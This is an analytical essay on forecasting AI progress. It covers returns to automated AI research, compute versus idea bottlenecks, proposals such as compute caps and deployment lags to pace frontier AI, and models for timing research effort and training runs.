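| Efficiency of the second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from improving it by another 1 percent |
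|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

At first, half of every improvement shows up in overall efficiency, which may be enough to keep the loop going. By the third row, less than a tenth does. The acceleration then fades unless AI learns to improve the first process too.

Some processes are close to the limit of how much they can improve. If programs use 50 percent of a chip's capacity, better ones can run at most twice as fast. AI will probably help most where tests take little time and compute, as in making finished models run faster, and least with new network designs, which may need a large training run to test.

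Other inputs can end a spurt in the same way, for example if experiments have to grow along with the leading models or new methods work only in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues add that a training run can take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again. They expect internet data to be too scarce to sustain even the current pace after 2028. AI agents can generate their own data for AI research by testing changes and seeing what happens, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

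### More AI researchers and better ones

Once AI can do all of the research, whether it keeps speeding itself up depends only on the return to research, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

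AI can't do all of the research yet, so Tadepalli's October paper separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of inference compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company gets much more work done on some tasks, but people still limit progress on the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same computing power more thinly over them. Research can keep speeding itself up only if both improve fast enough.

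Tadepalli's measure of efficiency grows by 0.92 log units a year and research inputs grow by 0.86, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold of one.

Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its test tasks. Tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Counting only the part of this progress that came from better software, Tadepalli found a return of 3.45, well above one.

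The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns were above one in 49 percent of the draws. The ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, so this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, and learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

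The result for capability looks too optimistic. The model assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. An experienced researcher may need only five minutes to decide which of forty ideas to test, but that doesn't make the decision easy for AI. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

### Narrow and broad ability

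AI progress could accelerate in the skills that AI research needs without accelerating in much else. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad. The loop requires only narrow ability. Broad ability also accelerates only if efficiency gains keep improving performance on other work, and this effect could weaken where good data are scarce. A company's models might then improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but only slowly at running a hospital ward.

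Narrow progress alone might not be enough for transformative AI. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence about Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far the doubling extends to messier work. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, however. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress by accident. An AI system used to raise a benchmark score might find a way to learn from a few examples or to keep learning after its release, and either would help with many other tasks.

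### When growth pays for more compute

More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, so the research loop doesn't have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this economic loop to that of the research loop, and the sum can exceed 1 even when neither loop does alone. If the research loop's strength is 0.56, the economic loop's must be 0.44 for the sum to reach 1. Counting only the training compute that the money buys, each ECI point would have to raise the budget by 0.44 / 6.5, or about 7 percent.

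That is plausible for one company. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year adds about 17 ECI points annually. That is 6 or 7 percent more revenue per point, although some of that growth came from customers slowly adopting existing abilities. The whole economy is far from it. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

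Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled both loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite. Tasks that resist automation didn't prevent the singularity if AI took over the remaining ones fast enough.

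The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it assumes much of what is in dispute. The economic loop is also slower than the research loop, because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while chip factories and data centres take years to build. Some may never be built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

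## How does the bottleneck change when transformative AI arrives?

Cancelling data centres would delay transformative AI a good deal if it needs more computing power than anyone has, but might hardly matter if it needs a new idea. The simple calculation below uses illustrative inputs to show how much the two forecasts differ.

### Waiting for an idea, or for compute

Suppose that transformative AI needs one discovery, and that each year there is a 10 percent chance of somebody making it. Then

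chance of no discovery after t years = 0.9^t

The chance that nobody has made the discovery falls to one half after 6.6 years, the median wait. The chance of a discovery within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If five years pass without a discovery, the median remaining wait is still 6.6 years, because failed searches in this model bring nobody any closer.

In practice nobody knows the yearly chance of a discovery, and a long period without one is a reason to lower the estimate. Someone who thinks 20 percent and 2 percent equally likely starts with an average of 11 percent. After ten years without a discovery, 20 percent is much less plausible, and the average drops to about 4 percent.

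Now suppose that known methods are enough, but transformative AI needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's best models. The wait then depends on growth:

years = ln 1,000 / (ln(growth in training compute) + ln(growth in efficiency))

With the long-run growth estimates used earlier, and two slower cases, this gives:

| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
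|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 2.7 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.6 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 8.5 |

The last row is there because efficiency probably wouldn't keep tripling if chips became scarce.

The size of the gap is the least certain input. At the fastest rate, with effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap would close in under a year and a millionfold gap in a little over five. A forecaster who doesn't know the gap has to spread the probability over many sizes. Suppose each of the next ten tenfold increases in effective compute is equally likely to be the one that suffices. At the fastest rate, effective compute goes through 1.13 tenfold increases in a year, so the chance that transformative AI arrives that year is about 11 percent. If it grows only 2.25-fold, it goes through 0.35 of a tenfold increase, and the chance is 3.5 percent.

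If fast growth lasts four more years and then gives way to slow growth, the two forecasts compare like this:

| Period | One missing discovery | Missing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 4 | 34% | 45% |
| Years 5 to 8 | 23% | 14% |
| Later, or never | 43% | 41% |

The two forecasters give nearly the same probability that transformative AI will arrive in the next eight years. But the second puts three quarters of that probability in the first four years, and should expect a long wait if the years of fast growth end without transformative AI. The first forecast is also less even than it looks if finding the missing idea takes experiments, because people can run more experiments while the number of chips is growing quickly.

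### A slowdown around 2030

Several limits could end the fast growth in compute at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They will build something, see what it earns and then decide whether to build more. Bigger projects also take longer from the first decision to the finished product. And the leading companies can expand their compute faster than the chip industry grows only until they have most of the world's AI chips, which would take about five years at recent rates.

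Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. It argued that such growth couldn't last, because training was expensive and chips were limited, and that the slowdown "may have already begun". Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. CSET named real obstacles but underestimated how much investors would pay to overcome them.

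They can't do so indefinitely, though. Anthropic's spending is now close to $40 billion a year. Five more years of fourfold growth would bring it to about $41 trillion, more than a third of what the world economy produces.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because over time

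growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

where λ is how much extra experiments help and β is how fast ideas get harder to find.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue. Under these assumptions, models that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

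Adding human researchers to the model changed little. With them included, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. There is weak evidence in the data that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. Allowing for this made more difference, raising the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The forecast dates now look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from the 2019–2025 trend, when horizons doubled every seven months, and progress has been faster since. Anthropic's doubled pace is also hard to reconcile with their model, unless the company ran many more experiments. The forecast is better read as an estimate of how long a slowdown would delay progress if AI couldn't compensate for it. If AI can, the delays would be shorter, and a strong enough research loop could remove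 them.

### When the idea comes last

Which input is missing may also affect how suddenly transformative AI arrives. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responded to a popular argument of the time that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within a few decades. The paper uses "singularity" to mean runaway progress in AI after it reaches human level.

If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest computer its developer can afford, with little left over for extra copies. Further progress can go only about as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the last thing missing, hardware will have improved beyond what was needed by the time the software works. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. It lets the developer immediately run a great many copies, or run one much faster than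 a person thinks. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed, adding that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck.

If a developer's affordable compute grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and the idea comes ten years after the hardware was ready, the overhang is 1.5^10, or about 58-fold. A developer that could have started with 1,000 AI researchers would instead start with about 58,000.

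Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) concludes that transformative AI would arrive gradually if it came early and sharply if it came late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, gradual arrival. That seems right if a single large idea is missing. But if transformative AI needs several medium-sized breakthroughs, as Altman expects, each could release part of the surplus, and the arrival could be both late and fairly gradual.

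In 2010 the case for a software bottleneck looked good. Sandberg noted that hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in AI. Adding researchers hadn't closed this gap, and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Then in 2012 AlexNet showed how well neural networks, an old idea, could work on two graphics chips. Over the next six years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew far faster than chips improved. There had arguably been a hardware overhang, which developers took years to use up because they had to raise money, build clusters and convince themselves that larger networks would keep working.

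Today the chips are already in use, so a discovery wouldn't put a large stock of idle processors to work. This weakens the 2010 version of the argument, but chips can be reassigned. A company with a much better method could move chips away from serving customers or from less promising experiments within days. It could also try to rent more. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

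A discovery could also make every chip more productive, even if chips are already heavily used. If somebody found out how to train a network on as little language as a person hears, and this cut training compute to a thousandth of today's level, a company would close the thousandfold gap without buying more chips.

Something like this happened on a small scale in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. They spent little on this training at first and could raise the spending quickly because they already had the chips, but the models' abilities still improved over months, not overnight. A larger discovery might take longer to exploit if it required training a new model from scratch, or almost no time if it worked as software around existing models, as the better harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 did.

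Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared if transformative AI arrived late and suddenly, after years of disappointing progress. He considered deliberately slowing hardware improvement as one remedy, but doubted anyone would want to do so.

### Caps on training, experiments and research

By 2026 some people wanted to restrict one of AI's inputs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities, but not a halt to training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that any policy that slows AI has to reduce one of its inputs or make companies use them less efficiently. A government should choose which input to target based on which is in short supply.

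If the missing thing is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, the earlier formula gives a rough comparison. It assumes that a cap on experimental compute would halve the yearly gain in efficiency, from 3 times to 1.5, which is a guess:

| Permanent policy | Training compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 times | 3 times | 2.7 |
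| Cap on experimental compute | 4.5 times | 1.5 times | 3.6 |
| Freeze on training compute | None | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Both | None | 1.5 times | 17 |

A freeze on training compute looks much better here than a cap on experiments, and it would also slow the part of efficiency growth that depends on scale. But it is easier to get around. felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training takes only about a tenth of research compute, so a company could keep using the other nine tenths to look for better methods. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a training run of the permitted size would match one that uses nine times as much compute today.

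The order changes if an idea is missing. If one of the laboratory's forty untested ideas is the discovery, testing five a year at random gives a 12.5 percent chance of finding it in the first year. A cap on experimental compute that allows only one test reduces this to 2.5 percent, while a cap on final training runs changes nothing unless the idea shows its value only at full scale. Better judgement about which idea to test would recover some of the loss. If the discovery isn't among the forty, somebody has to think of it, as Pearl thought of belief propagation, and neither cap does much to prevent that.

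Governments could limit research itself, but felipecalerof expects that restricting what companies, start-ups and academics may study would be politically very difficult. Limiting the AI that does research is more practical. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) conclude that a cap on research compute slows progress immediately, whereas a delay on using new models for research helps more in the long run. They would ideally combine the two. The delay should slow progress most if the remaining work is the kind that AI already speeds up, and less if it depends on a person's unexpected insight.

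A rule's details can easily make it ineffective. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support a California bill with both mechanisms but object to its exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Efficiency is rising so fast that a new model below this limit could probably outperform the older, larger models that companies would still be allowed to use. A company could therefore do its research with small new models and lose very little.

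Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their example company, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, so the cap would cut it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute will return to its old level after about a year, then keep growing as fast as before but a year behind. To keep slowing progress, the cap would have to keep falling.

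Lifland and colleagues propose a stricter version that reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that companies publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. A minimum for safety alone might not delay capabilities at all. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company that takes the extra safety compute from its customers still reaches every level of capability on the original date.

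These proposals cover American companies. Chinese developers have stayed only about seven months behind with far fewer chips, but their ability to keep up depends heavily on copying American models. Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to learn from.

### The overhang objection

Critics object that a temporary cap may gain no time. Suppose a government freezes training compute for two years while companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. When the freeze ends, they can run training 20 times as large as before (4.5 squared). In the simple model, this puts them back on their old path. The thousandfold gap still closes after about 2.7 years, plus the time it takes to train the bigger model, and the freeze only makes progress more abrupt near the end.

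felipecalerof accepts most of this and thinks it tells against short pauses. A six-month pause that ends well before AI becomes dangerous could even leave people with slightly less time at the stage when preparation helps most, because progress would be catching up just then. The remedy is to keep a slowdown in place throughout that stage and raise the limit gradually, so that no large jump is waiting at the end. felipecalerof also doubts that progress would return all the way to its old path. Companies with weaker models to sell would presumably have earned less and bought fewer chips.

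During a long slowdown, chips and methods keep improving, which makes the forbidden level cheaper to reach. More companies and countries become able to reach it, and whoever breaks the rule first gains more. Capping experimental compute helps because it slows the improvement in methods as well as their use, but it doesn't stop chips from accumulating.

If a discovery is missing, stopping all search for two years would delay the expected arrival of transformative AI by two years, because nobody has been getting steadily closer and there is no lost progress to catch up on. But the number of chips would keep growing, and by Shulman and Sandberg's argument AI would then arrive more abruptly. To make the arrival both later and gradual, a government would also have to slow the building of data centres. felipecalerof opposes that because it would deprive ordinary customers and scientific systems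 such as AlphaFold, which do a lot of good and carry little of the risk, of computing power.

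## Why is effort worth more at some times than at others?

A developer may pay too much for chips by buying them a year early, and a researcher may not finish a long line of work in time if it starts a year late. Between 2013 and 2015, several people worked out a general theory of how to time such decisions. Most of them cared about making AI safe, but the theory applies to any effort that has to produce results by some later date.

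### Ord's five considerations

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave five reasons why an hour of work could be worth far more in one decade than in another.

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will look like, is a reason to delay working on it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another risk was more serious, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. If she had waited, she would have had a better idea of what to do. Similarly, in ordinary AI research, somebody who spent 2015 refining LSTMs for language probably lost much of the benefit when the Transformer arrived two years later.

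The other four considerations favour working early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a group is heading in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't. Ord's example is a movement that develops specialists in one risk when it should be developing people who could work on several. If the movement has ten years, correcting the mistake after two gives it eight years of the better policy, while correcting it after eight gives it only two.

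Self-improvement is usually worth more early because there is more time to use the new skills. For example, someone who is going to get a university degree should usually get it early. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

Growth produces gains that produce further gains. Money invested at 3 percent above inflation doubles in about 23 years. A movement can grow much faster through recruiting, because recruits find more recruits. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The rapid growth stops once the movement has reached most of the people it can easily persuade, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or break up.

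Serial depth is the number of stages that must happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a problem needs many discoveries that each build on the last, work has to start early, because adding people at the end won't help much. Ord was least sure about this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead.

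Money, skills and influence are useful whatever the problem turns out to be, so nearsightedness affects them much less than it affects specific research. Ord guessed that doing specific research now could have less than a tenth of the value of doing it later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value if done early. He allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is real or persuades academics to take the subject seriously.

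Those factors are guesses, and they depend on how much time is left. When Ord wrote, the median expert in a recent survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, which was long enough for invested money to double. Over four years, invested money grows by only 13 percent, and a degree may take all four. A problem four years away is also easier to see, so the penalty for starting specific work is smaller. People can't safely plan for only one of these cases, because Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) gives an 80 percent interval for transformative AI of 3 to 100 years.

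### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Ord compared different kinds of work, while Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) how much one more unit of the same work adds. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but people can estimate the cost. They may not know the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor even to within a factor of ten.

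Cotton-Barratt supposed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Once people have put in D units of work they have the solution, and until then they have nothing. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D has little reason to think it likelier to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 than between 2,000 and 4,000. So he treated every doubling as equally likely, from a lower limit x up to an upper limit y. The chance of success before total effort reaches z is then

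chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, so each added year of effort adds less than the one before.

Suppose the effort needed lies somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range contains almost exactly ten doublings, so each has a 10 percent chance of containing the answer. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 adds as much chance of success as going from 500,000 to 1,000,000. The chance that one more year brings success is the slope of the curve, 1 / (z × ln 1,000), or 1 divided by 6.9 times the total effort so far:

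| Total effort so far (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Chance that one more year succeeds, as seen from the outset | The same chance, if all the work so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 67% | 1 in 690,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 900,000 | 98% | 1 in 6.2 million | 1 in 95,000 |

The third column accounts for the possibility that somebody has solved the problem by that point. A field that has spent 10,000 years without success can rule out the easier cases, so its chance is higher, at 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). The odds in the bottom right corner look good only because the model assumes that a million years is certainly enough, which people should doubt after 900,000 years of failure.

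The Pareto distribution from the insight-counting forecasts has no upper limit. With this distribution, one more unit of effort has an α/z chance of success after z units have failed. That chance is also inversely proportional to the work already done, so a year of effort is worth most on a problem that few people have tried.

### When the field keeps growing

Suppose total effort on this problem grows 26 percent a year, doubling every three years. Each doubling carries a 10 percent chance of success, so as seen from the outset the field has about a 3.3 percent chance in every calendar year, while each researcher's own chance halves every three years. The forecast described earlier gave a missing idea a fixed 10 percent chance each year. On Cotton-Barratt's account, a field can keep its chance roughly fixed only by growing, and its progress will slow if it stops growing.

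Other people would usually solve the problem eventually, so in a December 2014 follow-up Cotton-Barratt asked how much sooner extra work would bring the solution. An extra researcher-year brings it forward by 1/R years, where R is the number of researcher-years the field does annually when it succeeds. The field in the example does about 2,100 researcher-years of work a year when its total reaches 10,000. If it is about to succeed at that point, an extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by around four hours. If success is still 12 years away, the field will be 16 times as large by then, so the extra researcher-year saves 16 minutes.

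In this model it doesn't matter when the extra year happens, as long as it comes before the solution. Early work has an advantage only because the solution might come soon, and a funder has to weigh that against what the money could earn in the meantime. For a sole funder who could spend a dollar on research now or invest it for a year first, Cotton-Barratt found that research now is better as long as

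k × B / z > i

where B is the value of having the solution a year sooner, z is total spending so far, i is the interest rate, and k/z is the chance that one more dollar succeeds. If people think there's roughly an even chance of success within a thousand times the work done so far, k is about 1/15. With interest at 3 percent, a solution worth $1 billion a year then justifies research until total spending reaches about $2.2 billion. After that, an extra dollar does more good if the funder waits. So a large benefit and a neglected problem both favour spending early.

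The guess about a problem's difficulty affects the estimated value of working on it less than one might expect. For a field that grows exponentially, Cotton-Barratt's quick estimate of the value of a dollar is p × B / (R × ln(y/z)), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, B is the yearly benefit of success, R is current yearly spending, and z is total spending so far. For fusion, he guessed $1,000 billion a year in benefits, $5 billion a year in spending, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total work reached 100 times the work done so far, which gives a return of $22 per dollar. If a 50 percent chance required 10,000 times the work instead, the return would still be $11.

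When there is a deadline, the total effort made by then is what matters. That total is smaller if the deadline comes early, so Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave extra weight to risks that may come soon.

Fields with many separate problems should show the same pattern. In his theoretical argument, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are no more useful than easy ones. Each tenfold increase in difficulty then brings the same benefits but takes ten times the resources, so a field whose resources grow exponentially progresses linearly. Nicholas Rescher noticed this in 1978 when he counted first-rate scientific discoveries. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt adds the example of new drug approvals in the United States, which have been roughly linear despite exponentially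 growing resources, though he says this may have other causes. AI looks similar, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise steadily while training compute grows exponentially.

### Where logarithmic returns fail

Routine work has roughly constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a back yard. The owner can pay people to haul it away, and the last tonne costs about as much to remove as the first. Engineering whose cost people can estimate is more like this than like fusion.

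Many projects combine the two. If a task includes 1,000 years of predictable work as well as an unknown part, nobody can finish it in 900 years, however lucky they are. There may also be a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 years. Research is then a search for a shortcut, and it can save at most whatever remains of the 100,000 years. People who think scaling will certainly produce transformative AI see new ideas in much this way. Those who think it won't see no such fallback. Some problems may also be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and no amount of effort will solve them.

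A single number for difficulty also doesn't show why people fail. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether an approach is wrong or the problem is simply hard. One of its examples is a computer scientist seeking AGI who doesn't know which network design to use or at what scale the ability would appear.

Suppose, for illustration, that an approach has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds 50 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 5 percent if it's hard. After one failed year, the chance that the approach is sound drops to 42 percent. But if ten other approaches then fail for a year each, the problem is almost certainly hard, so the first approach's failure is only weak evidence against it, and its chance of being sound rises back to 48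 percent.

Wu shows that when researchers don't know how difficult the work will be, the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If they knew the difficulty, they would have no reason to go back. Many researchers, for example, had given up on neural networks before AlexNet. Early work on an idea can therefore be worth more than it seems at the time it fails, as long as somebody remembers it.

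### Time that money can't buy back

Cotton-Barratt's formula treats researcher-years as interchangeable, so ten people working for a thousand years would achieve the same as ten thousand people working for one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, assumed the opposite in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He thought safe AI would need more "serial research depth" because it depends on insights that build on each other, whereas developers could assemble unsafe AI from pieces that many teams produce at once. He concluded that slower economic growth would help. Commenters disputed this, and one pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that looks sequential. Even if his conclusion is wrong, it is useful to distinguish work that must be done in sequence from work that can be done in parallel.

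Suppose a project has a deadline in twenty years and needs 10,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely, plus eight discoveries that take two years each and have to come in order. A laboratory that does nothing for ten years can still finish the divisible work by hiring 1,000 people, but it will have made only five of the discoveries by the deadline. To make all eight, it needed to start on them by year four, perhaps with a handful of researchers. If the discoveries are what delays the project, starting them a year earlier lets it finish a year earlier. An extra researcher-year of divisible work saves a team of 1,000 about nine hours.

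An early start helps this much only in research that depends on earlier results. The laboratory with forty ideas and chips to test five, by contrast, could test all forty at once if it had enough chips.

By contrast, buying chips three years early helps a company with its work during those years but adds little to what it can do afterwards, as long as it could have bought them when it needed them. The company also pays more for the same computing power, since chips keep getting cheaper, and may end up with hardware that doesn't suit the method that eventually works. So if compute is the bottleneck, most of the money should be spent shortly before the chips are needed, whereas work on a sequence of discoveries should start as soon as possible if that is what limits progress.

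### Engineering with a five-year queue

That contrast does not hold when engineering has slow steps of its own. A data centre needs electricity, and in 2026 the equipment to supply it was very hard to get. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) put delivery times across the industry at five years. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, took up to four years to arrive (pv magazine, 2026). A company that discovers in 2029 that it needs another gigawatt by 2030 may not be able to buy it at any reasonable price.

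Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for construction as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Both sets of figures can be right if developers arrange power and order equipment before they break ground. The queues may also be shorter than they look, as The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* cites analysts who suspect that some buyers book the same capacity with several suppliers.

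The Next Web also reports that buyers now pay to reserve factory slots long before anyone approves the project. This makes sense if a reservation costs far less than a data centre, because the company can secure the slow parts early and postpone the expensive choice of chips. The project with eight discoveries called for the same approach, with a small early effort on whatever takes longest, whether research or engineering, and most of the spending later.

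### Research that gets cheaper

Early research can be wasteful if better tools arrive later, as Ord recognised. The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell several hundred-fold between 2019 and 2026, so anyone who used a large cluster in 2019 to study models of that ability could have done so far more cheaply by waiting.

Artificial researchers could make this effect much larger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, or somewhat fewer because some of the growth comes from extra spending on hardware. If AI can do the work, paying for a large amount of divisible research today looks like poor value.

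More artificial researchers would help less with work that has to happen in order, but better tools can save calendar time as well as money. In Trammell's example of raising a robot factory's productivity, a good enough simulator would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. In AI research, faster chips would shorten each experiment.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues, in reply to Yudkowsky, that more productive people can each do more in one working life before a successor has to start learning from scratch. A richer economy would therefore make research more sequential and help the kind of work he expected it to harm.

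Suppose better tools arrive four years from now and cut the time for each of the eight discoveries from two years to six months. A laboratory that waits for the tools finishes in year eight. One that starts today makes two discoveries by year four and the other six in the next three years, so it finishes in year seven, a year earlier. If the tools never arrive, starting today saves four years. At even odds, the expected saving is two and a half years, which is a good return if the early work takes only a few people. Hiring 1,000 people now for the divisible part is much harder to justify, because the laboratory could still finish that part later, perhaps at a small fraction of the cost.

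## When should a developer invest, and in what?

Like the laboratory with eight discoveries to make, a developer planning a large training run can start now with today's tools or wait for better ones. For a long computation on a fixed budget, the developer can calculate which is better.

### When waiting finishes a job sooner

In December 1999 a group at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory noticed that someone who starts a long calculation today may finish after someone who goes to the beach for two years and then buys a faster computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take L months on today's machine and the buyer waits t months, then

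finishing time = t + L × e^(−g × t)

where g is the growth rate of computing power. The first term is the wait and the second is the job, which gets shorter the longer the buyer waits. A brief wait of one month adds a month and saves about g × L months, so waiting helps only if g × L is greater than 1. With an 18-month doubling time, g is ln 2 / 18, or 0.0385 a month, and the limit is 1/g, or 26 months. Anyone with a shorter job should start it immediately.

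The best wait for a longer job is ln(g × L) / g:

| Length of the job on today's machine | Best wait | Total time until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | None | 20 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months |

In the last two rows, the buyer waits until the job has shrunk to 26 months and then starts.

### The longest useful training run

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the same reasoning to an AI developer who has a fixed budget and wants to do as much computation as possible by a deadline. Starting later lets the developer buy better chips but leaves less time to use them. The total computation is proportional to e^(g × S) × (T − S), where S is the starting date and T is the deadline. It is largest when T − S equals 1/g, the same limit as before.

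If only chips improved, at the rate estimated in 2022, the limit on a training run's length was 3.6 years. Better methods shorten the limit because a developer usually chooses a training recipe at the start and can't easily change it partway through. Adding Hernandez and Brown's estimate of efficiency growth lowered the limit to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget was also growing and it couldn't add chips during the run, the limit was 6.5 months. A developer that can add chips as money arrives has less reason to wait, and an update in May 2026 put its limit at 10.2 months.

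Growth rates have changed since 2022. Epoch AI now estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year for the same money. Combined with different estimates of algorithmic efficiency, this gives:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| None | 40 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 10 times | 4.6 months |
| 40 times | 3.0 months |

Epoch AI calculated the second row, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The other rows use the same formula. Tenfold growth is Ho's 2026 best guess, and fortyfold is roughly what a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic would imply. If part of the measured efficiency gain comes only from training larger models, waiting helps a run of fixed size less, and the true limits are longer.

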